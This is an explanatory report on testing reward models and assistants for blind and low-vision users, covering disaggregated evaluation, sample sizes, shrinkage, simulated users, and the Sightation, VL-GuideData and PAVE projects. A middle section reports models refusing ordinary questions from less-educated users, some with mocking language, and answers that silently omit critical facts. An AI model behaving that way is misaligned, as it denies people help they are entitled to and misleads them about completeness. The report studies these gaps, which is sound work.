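A real test would use many questions and several irrelevant sentences. If remarks about pens, mugs and umbrellas changed the table answer's lead by up to 0.4 points, a fall of 0.3 after "I use a screen reader" would not be evidence that the model had taken the screen reader into account. With a model judge that reads both answers at once, the tester should also try them in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first.

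### When the model misunderstands the statement

The comparison depends on what the reward model has learned about each statement. Elle's steering results suggest that some models will barely react to any of the statements. For those models, all the columns would look alike, and the test couldn't identify an assumed user.

A reward model could also have learned something false about what screen-reader users need. If sighted raters kept choosing tables for people who mentioned screen readers, the model might score a table 1.2 points above the alternative whether or not the user mentions one. A tester who relied only on adding such mentions might conclude that the model already assumes a screen-reader user.

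To guard against both problems, the tester can ask people with different abilities to choose between the same pairs, then calculate how well each group's choices agree with the no-statement scores, as Li and colleagues did for religion and age. The assumed user would be the one whose choices agree best. This is closer to what "assumed user" means, and the statements can then be used separately to test whether the model adjusts when someone explains their situation. Asking people is slower and more expensive than using statements, so a developer might screen many pairs with the statements and ask people about the doubtful ones.

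### The word "blind"

A reward model's scores may change in response to a disability without reflecting what the person needs. *ABLEIST* (2025) examined what language models wrote about job candidates and found that some stereotypes were more common when the candidate was blind. One was technoableism, which broadly means treating technology as the cure for disability. The paper examined generated text rather than reward scores, but a reward model built from a similar language model could have learned the same associations.

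The tester can compare "I'm blind" with "I use a screen reader" and "This will be read aloud". If only "I'm blind" changes the score gaps between answers, the model is probably responding more to the user's identity than to how the user will receive the answer. The tester could also pair a straightforward answer with one that suggests asking a relative to choose the plan. If "I'm blind" raises the patronising answer's score relative to the other, the model's reaction is prejudice rather than a sensible adjustment.

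"I have no disability" would be a poor choice for the irrelevant statement, and a statement about a fountain pen is safer. In the hiring scenarios, the models' texts about candidates listed as having no disability still had an average harm score of 43.3 per cent, because they included remarks that such a candidate would save the employer the cost of accommodations.

### Length

Supplying a check takes more words than telling the user to verify a price, so a higher score for the version with the check might reflect only its length. Correcting for length bias doesn't resolve this, because the correction can also remove a preference for useful detail. Instead, the tester can write a short and a long form of each version and compare versions only at matching lengths. Both word and character counts are worth matching where possible, because a table can have as many words as three sentences but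 many more characters, due to the symbols that mark its rows and columns.

### A default that suits most people

In the worked example, the model assumes a sighted user when the prompt doesn't mention ability. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most people who ask about phone plans are probably sighted.

The four pairs differ in how much the sighted majority would lose from getting the more accessible version. Choosing between a table and sentences involves a trade-off, but sighted readers lose nothing when a response says "the Saver plan" instead of "the green cell" or names the cheapest plan first. In those cases, it is a fault if the reward model scores the less accessible version higher, even if the prompt includes no statement about the user's abilities. For the table, it would be a fault if the model still scored the table higher after a user mentioned a screen reader, provided that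 people who use one choose the sentences.

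## Measuring results separately by users' abilities

A reward model that agrees with sighted people in all 90 of their comparisons and with screen-reader users in none of their 10 still scores 90 per cent overall. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to explain disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people.

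The number to report for a reward model is each group's agreement rate, which is how often the model ranks two answers the way members of the group do. Li and colleagues used this measure.

A reward model's highest possible score is usually below 100 per cent, because members of a group disagree. If a share q of them prefers answer A, the best single ranking matches that share of their choices, and two random members agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². When two members agree 70 per cent of the time, q is about 0.82, so a reward model that matched 80 per cent of the group's choices would be doing nearly as well as it could.

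### Choices in the design

Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and must rule out other explanations. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. A first test of a reward model for blind users would probably be exploratory too.

The developer can score any pair of answers and fix a problem before training an assistant. Outsiders may be more credible and notice needs the developer overlooks, but they usually have access only to the finished assistant. As a compromise, an organisation of blind people could choose the questions and publish the results while the developer scores the answers. Participants should hear the answers in the actual app, since a table that works on a test page may not work there.

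Other differences between the groups can distort the result. Age, for example, affected listening speed in Bragg and colleagues' study, so comparing young blind people with older sighted people would mix the effects of age and sight. Testing only younger people would remove the age difference but hide any problem that affects only older blind people. Barocas and colleagues recommend that a confirmatory study cover a range of values for each such factor.

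Existing data are cheap but may not show which users belong to the groups being compared. PRISM has no field for disability. Product logs reflect real use, but they rarely record users' abilities, and users may not have agreed to have their data used this way. Collecting new data costs more but can solve both problems if people can use the collection tool. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many disabled people could not record and upload the samples needed for a project.

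The way developers report a gap affects how large it looks. Agreement rates of 95 per cent for one group and 90 per cent for another look similar, but the second group gets wrong rankings twice as often. Also reporting the disagreement rates makes this difference clear.

Agreement is also a flawed measure of quality. Barocas and colleagues warn that a disaggregated evaluation means nothing if its "ground truth" labels are wrong in unknown ways. A reward model could match blind and low-vision (BLV) people's choices perfectly and still reward mistakes they couldn't see, like those in Huh and colleagues' study. A second measure, such as whether the user correctly identified the cheapest phone plan, would catch some of these mistakes.

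Collecting new data also requires more work from groups that are already at a disadvantage, and a dataset that records who is disabled can harm them if it leaks or someone misuses it. Some people may not want the evaluation to happen at all. Publishing every judgement lets others check the results, but in a small group, a person's age, town and type of screen reader might be enough to identify them.

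### Choosing the groups

Users are harder to group by ability than by most demographic attributes. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a "long tail" of disability, meaning many conditions that each affect few people, and notes that one person may have several. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that impairments vary between people and over time, and usually occur together.

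The number of groups grows quickly with the number of abilities measured. Dividing people into two levels each for seeing, reading and checking gives eight groups. A study that needed 55 people in each group would have to recruit 440, and some combinations of abilities would be rare.

Ability can change within a day. Guo and colleagues point out that the timing of medication can make tremor better or worse. Someone with low vision might read a screen in the morning and switch to speech when their eyes are tired. A developer should therefore record both how participants took in the answers during the session and how they usually do.

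Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, show that the definition of disability changes which data a designer collects. Under a medical definition, the designer looks for conditions and impairments. Under a social one, the designer looks for functional limitations and barriers in the environment, and under a relational one, for the support a person needs. For a reward model, the practical options are these:

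| Basis for the group | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, such as macular disease | Often already on record | People with the same diagnosis can have very different abilities |
| Assistive technology in use, such as a screen reader | Shows how the answer reaches the user | Doesn't show speed, skill or ability to check |
| Measured task ability, such as time taken to find a price | Closest to what makes an answer better | Takes time to measure and depends on the task |

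Even a careful clinical measurement can be a poor guide to reading. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) used published data on 56 people with low vision to test how well the smallest letter they could identify on an eye chart predicted the smallest print in which they could read sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 1.5 chart lines. People with damage to the centre of the retina may recognise single letters but be unable to read sentences of the same size. Diagnosis and contrast sensitivity helped predict who would read better or worse than their letter score suggested, but the correlation was only 0.38.

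Grouping users by assistive technology is probably the best way to start testing layout, because the technology determines whether they see a table or hear it. Reading time and checking ability need to be measured directly. A five-minute task with two short answers could measure both, and it would identify sighted people who also have difficulty with reading or checking.

Some people won't want to disclose information about their abilities. Data such as mouse movements can reveal a disability, according to Communications of the ACM, but developers who inferred it this way would take the decision about disclosure away from the user.

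### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a reward model matches sighted people's choices 70 per cent of the time and screen-reader users' choices 60 per cent of the time. The number of independent judgements needed in each group to detect that gap is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, at which a test finds a gap one time in 20 when none exists. The 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times in five. The formula gives about 356 judgements per group.

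Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because someone who dislikes tables will tend to reject all of them. The design effect shows how much this raises the total:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

BLV participants in the 2022 Wikipedia study made an average of 17 judgements each. If each person makes m = 17 judgements and the correlation ρ between one person's judgements is 0.1, the design effect is 2.6. Each group would then need about 926 judgements from 55 people.

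The table applies the same assumptions to smaller groups. The last column shows how far agreement would have to fall below 70 per cent for the study to detect the gap four times in five, if both groups were the same size.

| People per group | Judgements | Equivalent independent judgements | Smallest gap it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 102 | 39 | 31 points |
| 12 | 204 | 78 | 22 points |
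| 16 | 272 | 105 | 19 points |
| 40 | 680 | 262 | 12 points |
| 55 | 935 | 360 | 10 points |

Most samples of BLV people are near the top of this table. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025) reports that accessibility studies often have between six and 12 BLV participants, because blindness is uncommon and recruitment is difficult. Its own 12 participants were aged 27 to 78. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) had 15 screen-reader users, several of whom used more than one screen reader. Samples this small can reveal that a table is unusable, but they can't show that a reward model serves blind and sighted people equally well. A study with 12 people in each group would probably miss a gap of 15 points, so finding no gap is weak evidence that none exists.

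Asking each person for more judgements doesn't help much. Doubling the judgements per person from 17 to 34 would reduce the number of people needed only from 55 to about 45, and no number of judgements would reduce it below 36. If the correlation were 0.3, the study would need 122 people making 17 judgements each.

Recruiting more sighted people helps, and they are easier to find. If the sighted group is large enough for its agreement rate to be known almost exactly, about 27 screen-reader users are enough to detect the ten-point gap. Participants' pay may not be the main obstacle. BLV participants in the Wikipedia study earned $75 each, and at that rate 55 people would cost $4,125, a small expense for a large AI company.

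### Estimates for very small groups

Some groups will stay small. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category. The results might then not show how well a model works for people who are deaf and blind and read braille.

Statistical models can use information from larger groups to improve the estimate for a small one. *A structured regression approach* reports much more accurate results from this than from averaging each group separately, including for groups with fewer than 25 observations. For a medical trial with ten subgroups of 2 to 29 patients, *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) calculates that full sharing of information made each subgroup's estimate as precise as one based on 54 to 78 patients.

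The usual method, called shrinkage, pulls each group's result towards the overall average:

estimate = w × group's result + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the groups' true rates typically vary, and s is the uncertainty in this group's result. A small sample makes s large, which makes w small and the pull strong.

Suppose overall agreement is 70 per cent, but braille users' agreement is 40 per cent in a sample worth 20 independent judgements. If groups' true rates typically vary by eight points, w, the weight on the group's own result, is about 0.35 and the estimate for braille users is 60 per cent. That estimate is sensible if their low result was mostly bad luck, but if their true rate is 40 per cent, it understates the gap from overall agreement by two-thirds.

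Shrinkage towards the overall average may well give poor estimates for groups such as blind users. According to *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), bias is likely to be larger for subgroups that differ from the population. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) used simulated school test scores to compare strong shrinkage towards the overall average with a method that borrows mainly from similar groups. For groups of three people or fewer, the average error was 6.8 points with strong shrinkage and 19.3 with the other method, largely because the simulation had placed those groups' true averages near the overall one. In a more varied simulation, with groups of 11 to 30 people, strong shrinkage no longer had an advantage, with an average error of 8.7 points against 7.8.

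The choice of which groups the model combines also matters for people with several disabilities. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that handle one grouping at a time from models that fit all of them together. A joint model could use data from blind people and from dyslexic people to estimate results for someone who is both, though it might miss difficulties that arise only from having both disabilities. With either kind of model, developers should publish the raw result beside the adjusted one so that readers can see how much of a gap the adjustment removed.

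### Tests of assistants' answers about disability

Researchers have more often compared the answers of finished assistants than the scores of reward models. *AccessEval* pairs 234 ordinary questions with 2,106 versions that mention one of nine types of disability. For example, one question is how to plan for an emergency fund, and its paired version adds "as a person with Speech Impairments". The full results cover 21 models, and another language model judged their answers.

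The judge's score fell by at least 5 per cent in 23 to 57 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Such falls were most common for questions about speech impairments, at 48 per cent of pairs on average, compared with 37 per cent for vision. Some answers recommended captions to people with impaired vision, or screen readers to people with impaired hearing.

These percentages include only the pairs in which the score fell. If scores varied at random, they would rise in about as many pairs as they fell, so a figure near 50 per cent can look worse than it is. But separate tests found lower average scores for the disability questions in all 21 models, so random variation isn't the whole explanation.

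The two versions of a question may also differ in difficulty. Answering how parents can support a child with a vision impairment at home requires knowledge that the general question doesn't. GPT-4o helped to write the questions, many of which concern a disabled person other than the user. The judge scored relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity, so the results don't show whether a blind person could use an answer's layout. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), a related audit of how well answers include disabled people, covers only general-purpose questions and answers in English.

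### Users described as less educated or less fluent

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models, now very old, by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. All three were less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent with no biography. About 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

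The biographies were exaggerated, which may have exaggerated the effect. A more recent test, *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), described the user in a single line and found little change. It gave five assistants this description as a stored note, then asked 100 everyday questions whose answers needed critical facts, such as a safety warning. The share of answers missing a critical fact rose by at most eight percentage points when the note mentioned dyslexia, low income, leaving school at 15 or having English as a second language, and most of these changes could have been due to chance.

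A stored preference for "short, simple answers" had a much larger effect. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers that omitted a critical fact rose from 16 to 64 per cent, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it rose from 4 to 14 per cent. Across the five models, between 78 and 96 per cent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. People who ask for short answers because listening takes time could therefore miss critical facts without knowing it. An evaluation that grouped people only by disability could overlook this problem, because the omissions result from the stored preference.

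The wording of a request can affect the quality of the answer even when the request doesn't describe the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open-weight models. Each one-point improvement in a quality such as organisation or spelling, rated on a four-point scale, went with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of 0.21 points. The automated judge's scores correlated only 0.55 with people's, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

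Spoken requests show a similar but weaker pattern. In *RedVox* (2026), six of eight speech models gave significantly worse responses to non-native speakers of English, but most of the differences were negligible.

### Finding the source of a gap

A gap between groups of users in the answers they get from an assistant may not come from the reward model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute, because raters tend to reward answers that confirm what they believe, and because training may discourage a model from answering someone it could mislead. They didn't test either explanation. Other possible causes are the pretraining text, rules about refusals, and the app. In Cahyono's experiment, the assistants may have followed the stored request for short answers too literally. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the less fluent requests may have been harder to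 understand.

Barocas and colleagues describe a way to separate such causes. Researchers testing commercial speech recognition had Black and white people speak the same words. Because the words were the same, the part of the system that predicts likely word sequences couldn't explain the higher error rate for Black speakers, so the likely cause was the part that processes sound.

A developer can do the same by having the reward model score fixed answers, as in a paired test, so that the assistant can't cause a wrong ranking. The developer can then correct the reward model, train the assistant again and check whether the gap in its answers shrinks. The developer can also compare the assistant before and after preference training. A gap that existed before this training must have started elsewhere, although the reward model may have made it larger.

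Finding no gap between groups of users doesn't show that the reward model works for all of them either. If an assistant answers every question about phone plans with a table, comparing its outputs across groups would show no gap, even though it fails the people who can't use tables.

### Simulated impairment

Because BLV participants are hard to recruit, designers sometimes simulate an impairment. A simulator might blur the screen or remove the centre of the picture so that a sighted designer can look for problems. *VIP-Sim* (2025) reports that almost no studies had checked their simulations with people who have the impairment. Its team did this check, and the participants had only slight concerns about being simulated when the tool represented their vision well, but they worried that designers might use a simulator instead of including them.

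In Chen's tests, an image filter based on each low-vision reader's measured vision made most of the tested models closely match the group's average reading limit. But for individual readers, the filtered results were one to two chart lines less accurate than assuming that people could read sentences in the smallest print they could recognise on a letter chart. The filter used two measurements of each reader's vision and couldn't reproduce damage that those measurements didn't capture.

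A designer can use a simulator to see that pale grey text is probably too faint, but a blurred screen won't show how fast an experienced user listens or which keyboard shortcuts they use. Sighted people who try a screen reader for an hour may find every answer slow, including those that regular users can move through easily.

### Language models that play disabled users

Developers can also tell a language model to answer as a disabled person. This is practical for thousands of answers, but the evidence that it works is poor. When Chen described readers' vision to three leading models, the models mostly copied the stated letter-chart result as the reading limit, and their predictions were no better than that rule. When Chen told 14 models that their vision was blurred and asked them to name objects in clear photographs, the description had no effect on accuracy. People could only guess at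 the strongest blur, but models told they had that blur still named 84 to 98 per cent of the photographs correctly. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered every model's accuracy, in seven cases by about as much as it lowered people's.

The models also failed to reproduce differences in preference. In one study, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. The models chose two lines whichever kind of viewer they simulated, so a test with only the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers would have made the simulation look perfect.

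Similar problems arise when models stand in for users of an app. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), a model completed more tasks than people did and found fewer places where a user might fail. One person forgot which icon to press, but the model had a saved record of every earlier step. Likewise, someone listening to the phone-plan table has to remember the first price while hearing the third, but a model with the whole table in its input would not. *PersonaEval* (2026) offers a ready-made system for simulated user studies but still calls for comparison with real users' behaviour.

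Models are more useful when developers ask them to estimate how a group would perform. The three leading models in Chen's study estimated 80 to 98 per cent of the accuracy that people lost to blur, though they were much less reliable for single photographs. Giving a model a few of a person's real answers also helps. Given ten of a viewer's choices about subtitle line breaks, models predicted the other 20 with 72 to 76 per cent accuracy. A simple predictor reached 74 per cent with the same ten choices, and adding a description of the viewer made no difference. Chen also cites a study of 40 people with low vision in which one example answer raised GPT-4o's agreement with each person from 0.59 to 0.70, while information about their vision alone didn't raise it.

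These results suggest that it is better to change a reward model's input than to describe the user to it. Instead of telling a model judge that it is blind, a developer could give it the exact words a screen reader would speak, in order. This would expose a missing colour cue or 12 repetitions of "check mark button", although no one seems to have tested whether the resulting scores match blind people's preferences. The judge could find some bad answers cheaply, but it couldn't replace the 55 people because it would still have a perfect memory and unlimited patience.

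## Reward signals built for blind and low-vision users

Three projects from 2025 and 2026, Sightation, VL-GuideData and PAVE, built the needs of blind and low-vision people into the training data or the reward, so the result depends less on whether a rater thinks of these users. All three train or score models that describe pictures or video. In each one, sighted people or a model judge still made most of the judgements.

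### Sightation: judging descriptions instead of writing them

In *Sightation Counts*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out to have AI models describe school science diagrams for blind and low-vision learners. Sighted people can write such descriptions, but the work is slow, and the results reflect what a few writers think is worth mentioning. The team therefore had models write the descriptions and asked sighted people only to judge them. On a conference poster, they cite lower cost and less bias as the reasons.

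GPT-4o mini and the open model Qwen2-VL-72B each described about 5,000 diagrams twice. One description came straight from the diagram. For the other, the model first wrote questions and answers covering what a BLV person would need to know, then used them as a guide. Thirty sighted annotators judged all four descriptions for about 1,000 of the diagrams. They picked the better description from each model's pair, rated all four on qualities such as factuality and succinctness, and copied out the most useful sentence from each. The team turned this work into 16,000 preference pairs:

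| Pairs | How the team decided which description won |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Annotators chose between two descriptions by the same model |
| 4,000 | Descriptions came from different models, and the one with the higher average rating won |
| 10,000 | One copy of a description lost its best sentence, another copy lost some other sentence, and the second copy won |

Only one pair in eight comes from a direct choice between two complete descriptions. The largest group of pairs is based on selections of the best sentences, but the documentation is inconsistent about who made those selections. An appendix attributes them to blind and low-vision (BLV) annotators who listened to the text, but the instructions for the task are written for the sighted group, and the task is missing from the BLV participants' instructions.

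The annotators knew that the project was for BLV people, but they were instructed to choose the description they thought was better and could rely on a general impression. The preference labels therefore recorded what sighted people liked, although the guide questions were written for a BLV reader. Sighted people's preferences could conflict with those of BLV readers. Sighted annotators found GPT-4o mini's unguided descriptions more informative than its guided ones (4.37 out of 5 against 4.03), but in the later evaluation the BLV ratings were higher for the guided ones as summaries (3.33 against 2.95).

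Kang and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen2-VL models on the pairs with DPO. They avoided a general reward model because one trained on ordinary data might not represent BLV preferences. This concern was reasonable because Kapur and Kreiss had already found that common metrics followed sighted ratings more closely. But DPO learns its reward from the pairs it trains on, so the reward reflected the preferences of the 30 annotators instead of those of general raters.

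### What the educators thought of the trained models

Seventeen teachers from schools for the blind, eight of them blind or low-vision (BLV) and nine sighted, evaluated the results. The BLV teachers judged the text alone. They rated how succinct and varied it was, and how useful it would be as a summary, for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended questions.

The table gives the effect of preference training on their ratings as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The model names include the number of parameters in billions.

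| Quality | 2B | 2B with guide | 7B | 7B with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Varied | 0.87 | 1.08 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Useful as a summary | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Useful for multiple-choice questions | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.54 | 0.00 |
| Useful for open-ended questions | 1.01 | 0.90 | −0.74 | −0.19 |
| Average of all five | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

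Training seems to have helped the 2B model but had no effect on the 7B model, or slightly harmed it. Training and the guide together raised the 7B model's ratings by an average of 0.58. Since training added only 0.01 when the guide was already in use, most of that gain probably came from the guide rather than the preference data. The paper's introduction gives the 2B model's average gain in usefulness as 1.67, but the three usefulness effects for that model average about 0.5.

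Even the positive figures are uncertain. The educators rated the trained and untuned descriptions in separate sets, and different people seem to have rated each set. For open-ended questions, the 2B model's raw score fell from 3.15 to 2.28 after training, yet the reported effect is 1.01. Kang and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores between sets, so the gain depends on how they put the ratings on a common scale. Eight BLV educators covered seven comparisons, so each figure is probably based on ratings from only one or two people.

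Two direct comparisons are easier to interpret because the educators saw both descriptions of each diagram. Each compared a small trained model that used the guide with a larger untuned model. The BLV figures here average the three usefulness ratings. Sighted educators gave a single estimate of how useful a description would be to BLV people, and the model judge's figures average four other qualities.

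| Comparison | BLV educators | Sighted educators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 72B → trained 7B | 3.78 → 4.43 | 3.35 → 2.98 | 4.10 → 3.65 |
| Untuned 7B → trained 2B | 4.20 → 4.35 | 4.65 → 4.28 | 3.92 → 3.55 |

Most of the sighted educators have taught blind pupils for 20 years or more, yet their estimates were the opposite of the blind and low-vision (BLV) educators' judgments. The model judge's output matched the sighted educators' estimates. A developer who relied on either would have discarded the descriptions that the BLV educators found more useful.

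Seeing the diagrams gave the sighted educators one advantage. They rated the trained 2B model less factual than the untuned 7B model (4.50 against 4.75), a difference nobody could have noticed from the text alone.

### VL-GuideData: from fear to clock directions

Several of the same researchers then studied how these users navigate streets and rooms, where a wrong description can cause an injury. For *Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) collected photographs, requests such as "Enter the market", and step-by-step directions written by vision-language models. The revised version, *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, calls the dataset VL-GuideData and its scoring model VL-Guide-S.

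In the first round, six blind and low-vision people rated directions in face-to-face interviews. They rated whether the directions would be frightening to follow, whether they could act on them, and whether the directions were sufficient and concise. Four people, two of them from the first round, rated more directions online with their screen readers.

For the larger test set, Kim and colleagues recruited 25 sighted annotators. They reasoned that a sighted person can't judge what BLV people would experience when following the directions, so they replaced the fear and actionability criteria with features that anyone can check against the photograph. The annotators counted wrong directions ("at 2 o'clock") and wrong distances ("five steps"), and looked for invented or repeated content. Actionability remained only as part of a safety score, which was lower for instructions containing verbs such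 as "watch", "see" or "drive".

Sighted annotators are well suited to counting wrong directions. But directions can match the photograph and still tell a BLV person to cross a road in a way they would never attempt alone. BLV participants can judge that without seeing the photograph, so the team could have had sighted annotators check the directions for accuracy while BLV participants continued rating fear.

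The requests also came from proxies. GPT-4o mini wrote 8,149 of them for 1,150 photographs, and 24 sighted people decided which ones a BLV person might plausibly make. Their guidelines required them to reject requests that relied on colour or sound, on the grounds that a BLV person would have trouble perceiving either. The rule about sound was itself a mistaken assumption about ability, in a project that was trying to remove such assumptions. Most blind people hear well, and one of the project's own BLV participants listed audible pedestrian signals as a main navigation aid.

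The sighted annotators also corrected the directions they had scored. In the preference pairs, the corrected version is preferred over a model's version that scored below 2.5 out of 5. A gap that wide is easy for a reward model to learn, but the model can learn little from it about which of two good answers a BLV person would prefer. GPT-4o mini, not a sighted or BLV person, scored the training set, giving each response marks out of 100 on the same seven criteria.

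### How the scoring models did

VL-Guide-S learns in two stages. A vision-language model first learns to predict people's overall scores on two general datasets of pictures and text. Kim and colleagues then freeze it and use its internal representation z of each response to predict a separate score for every criterion:

predicted scores = Wz + b

Ridge regression fits the weights W and b by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The weak point is z, which comes from training on general ratings. If that training discarded a distinction that matters only to blind and low-vision people, the second stage can't recover it.

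The team used Kendall's correlation to test existing scorers against the BLV participants' ratings. This measure compares how two raters order the same items. On the scale used here, 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Scorer | General caption test | BLV participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | −2.3 |
| ImageReward, a reward model | 49.8 | −3.1 |
| BLIP-Score | 57.1 | 10.1 |
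| BLIP-Score after training on 11,200 pairs | 51.7 | 10.3 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 10 means that the scorer and the participants ordered about 55 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The extra training used pairs of GPT-4o mini answers, one structured and one unstructured, and hardly changed the result. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of BLV data. Another possible reason is that 11,200 of the GPT-4o mini pairs contained little that BLV people cared about.

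These are small, simple scorers. One larger model, InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward, was slightly more accurate than VL-Guide-S in the tests with BLV-related requests, which the team attributes to overfitting. VL-Guide-S did well across the tests overall and was far faster than models that write out their judgements, but the team still describes its performance on VL-GuideData as limited.

### PAVE: a reward that puts correctness first

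*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took its criteria from VL-GuideData but started with better questions. Its videos and questions came from an earlier dataset, EgoBlind. Blind and low-vision people had filmed the videos in daily life and verified the questions. EgoBlind's reference answers, however, were often poor. For example, the answer to "How do I open this suitcase?" was "Just open it."

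GPT-4o mini scored each old answer out of 100 on six criteria: direction, distance, safety and actionability, absence of invented content, sufficiency, and conciseness. Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote those that scored below 85, and four reviewers checked every question and answer against the video. Li and colleagues don't say whether any reviewer was blind or had low vision, though the task seems to require sight. Some changes were serious. When a user asked whether it was clear to cross the street, the old answer was "Yes" and the new one was "No", with a warning about a vehicle moving on the right.

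After ordinary training on these answers, the model practises by writing eight answers to each question. GPT-4o mini decides whether each answer is correct (C is 1 or 0) and gives it a quality score S from 0 to 5. The reward is:

R = 2C + S/5

R is between 0 and 1 for a wrong answer and between 2 and 3 for a correct one, so any correct answer scores at least one point higher than any wrong one. In one of the team's examples, a user needs to open a door. "Pull the door handle" is correct but gets only 3 for quality, so R is 2.6. An answer that also says where the handle is and which way to pull gets 5, so R is 3.

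A group of eight teaches the model something only if the rewards differ, so PAVE filters the groups:

| The eight answers | Used for training? |
|---|---|
| Some correct, some wrong | Yes |
| All correct, with quality scores at least 2 points apart | Yes |
| All correct, with closer quality scores | No |
| All wrong | No |

The model then learns from each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are correct, four are wrong, and all score 4 for quality, the rewards are 2.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight are correct, but four score 5 for quality and four score 3, the rewards are 3.0 and 2.6, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Correctness comes first within a group, but when answers differ only in style, those differences affect the model as strongly as differences in correctness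 would.

The ordering also protects users only from errors that GPT-4o mini detects. A wrong answer that the model classifies as correct earns at least 2 points.

### PAVE's results, and who marked them

Li and colleagues compared three small models with versions trained on the same rewritten answers under EgoBlind's simpler method. The test had 1,091 questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Change in quality score (0–5) | Change in answer length |
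|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.49% → 63.79% (+4.30 points) | +0.11 | Almost none |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.88% → 67.00% (+4.12 points) | +0.22 | −37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.81% → 55.64% (+0.83 points) | −0.01 | −50.8% |

Qwen shortened its answers the most and improved the least, gaining 0.83 points, or nine questions. Its average answer shrank from 14.7 tokens to 7.2, which would save a listener roughly two seconds, but its accuracy fell from 50.0 to 45.8 per cent on questions beginning with "How" and from 41.3 to 36.5 per cent on those beginning with "Where". A blind person is most likely to need the missing words in answers to these two kinds of question.

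With everything else in place, adding the filtered reward training raised accuracy by only 0.37 to 0.91 points, or four to ten questions. Most of the improvement came earlier, from the rewritten answers and from a rule that chooses instructions based on the question's first word.

Li and colleagues report no ratings of PAVE's answers by BLV people. GPT-4o mini produced the quality measure, the "BLV Score", and had also screened the reference answers and supplied the training rewards. If it scores some kinds of answers higher than BLV people would, training would move PAVE's answers towards those kinds and the test would record an improvement.

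In one example that suggests how this might happen, a user asks whether the way to an escalator is clear, and PAVE replies "No." GPT-4o mini gave that reply full marks for quality. It is correct and brief, but someone with a cane might well want to know that a person is standing in the way, because a person, unlike a barrier, can move.

### What the criteria lost on the way

BLV people contributed something different to each project, and models did more of the judging in the later ones.

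| Project | BLV people | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightation | Rated the trained models' descriptions | Supplied the preference labels | Wrote the descriptions |
| VL-GuideData | Shaped the criteria and rated some directions | Filtered requests; scored and corrected the test set | Wrote most requests; scored the training set |
| PAVE | Filmed the videos and verified the questions, for EgoBlind | Checked the rewritten answers | Rewrote answers, gave rewards and marked the test |

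After sighted annotators replaced the six interviewees, the data no longer included the question about fear, and the annotators answered "Can I do this?" partly by looking for the wrong verbs. Replacing the annotators with GPT-4o mini also removed the separate scores. PAVE lists six criteria, but the reward contains only one quality score, so nobody can tell whether the judge favored conciseness at the expense of sufficiency. Kim and colleagues had found that sufficiency had the most influence on annotators' overall ratings, and that annotators often thought the directions lacked necessary information. A separate score for sufficiency in the reward might have kept Qwen's answers from becoming so short.

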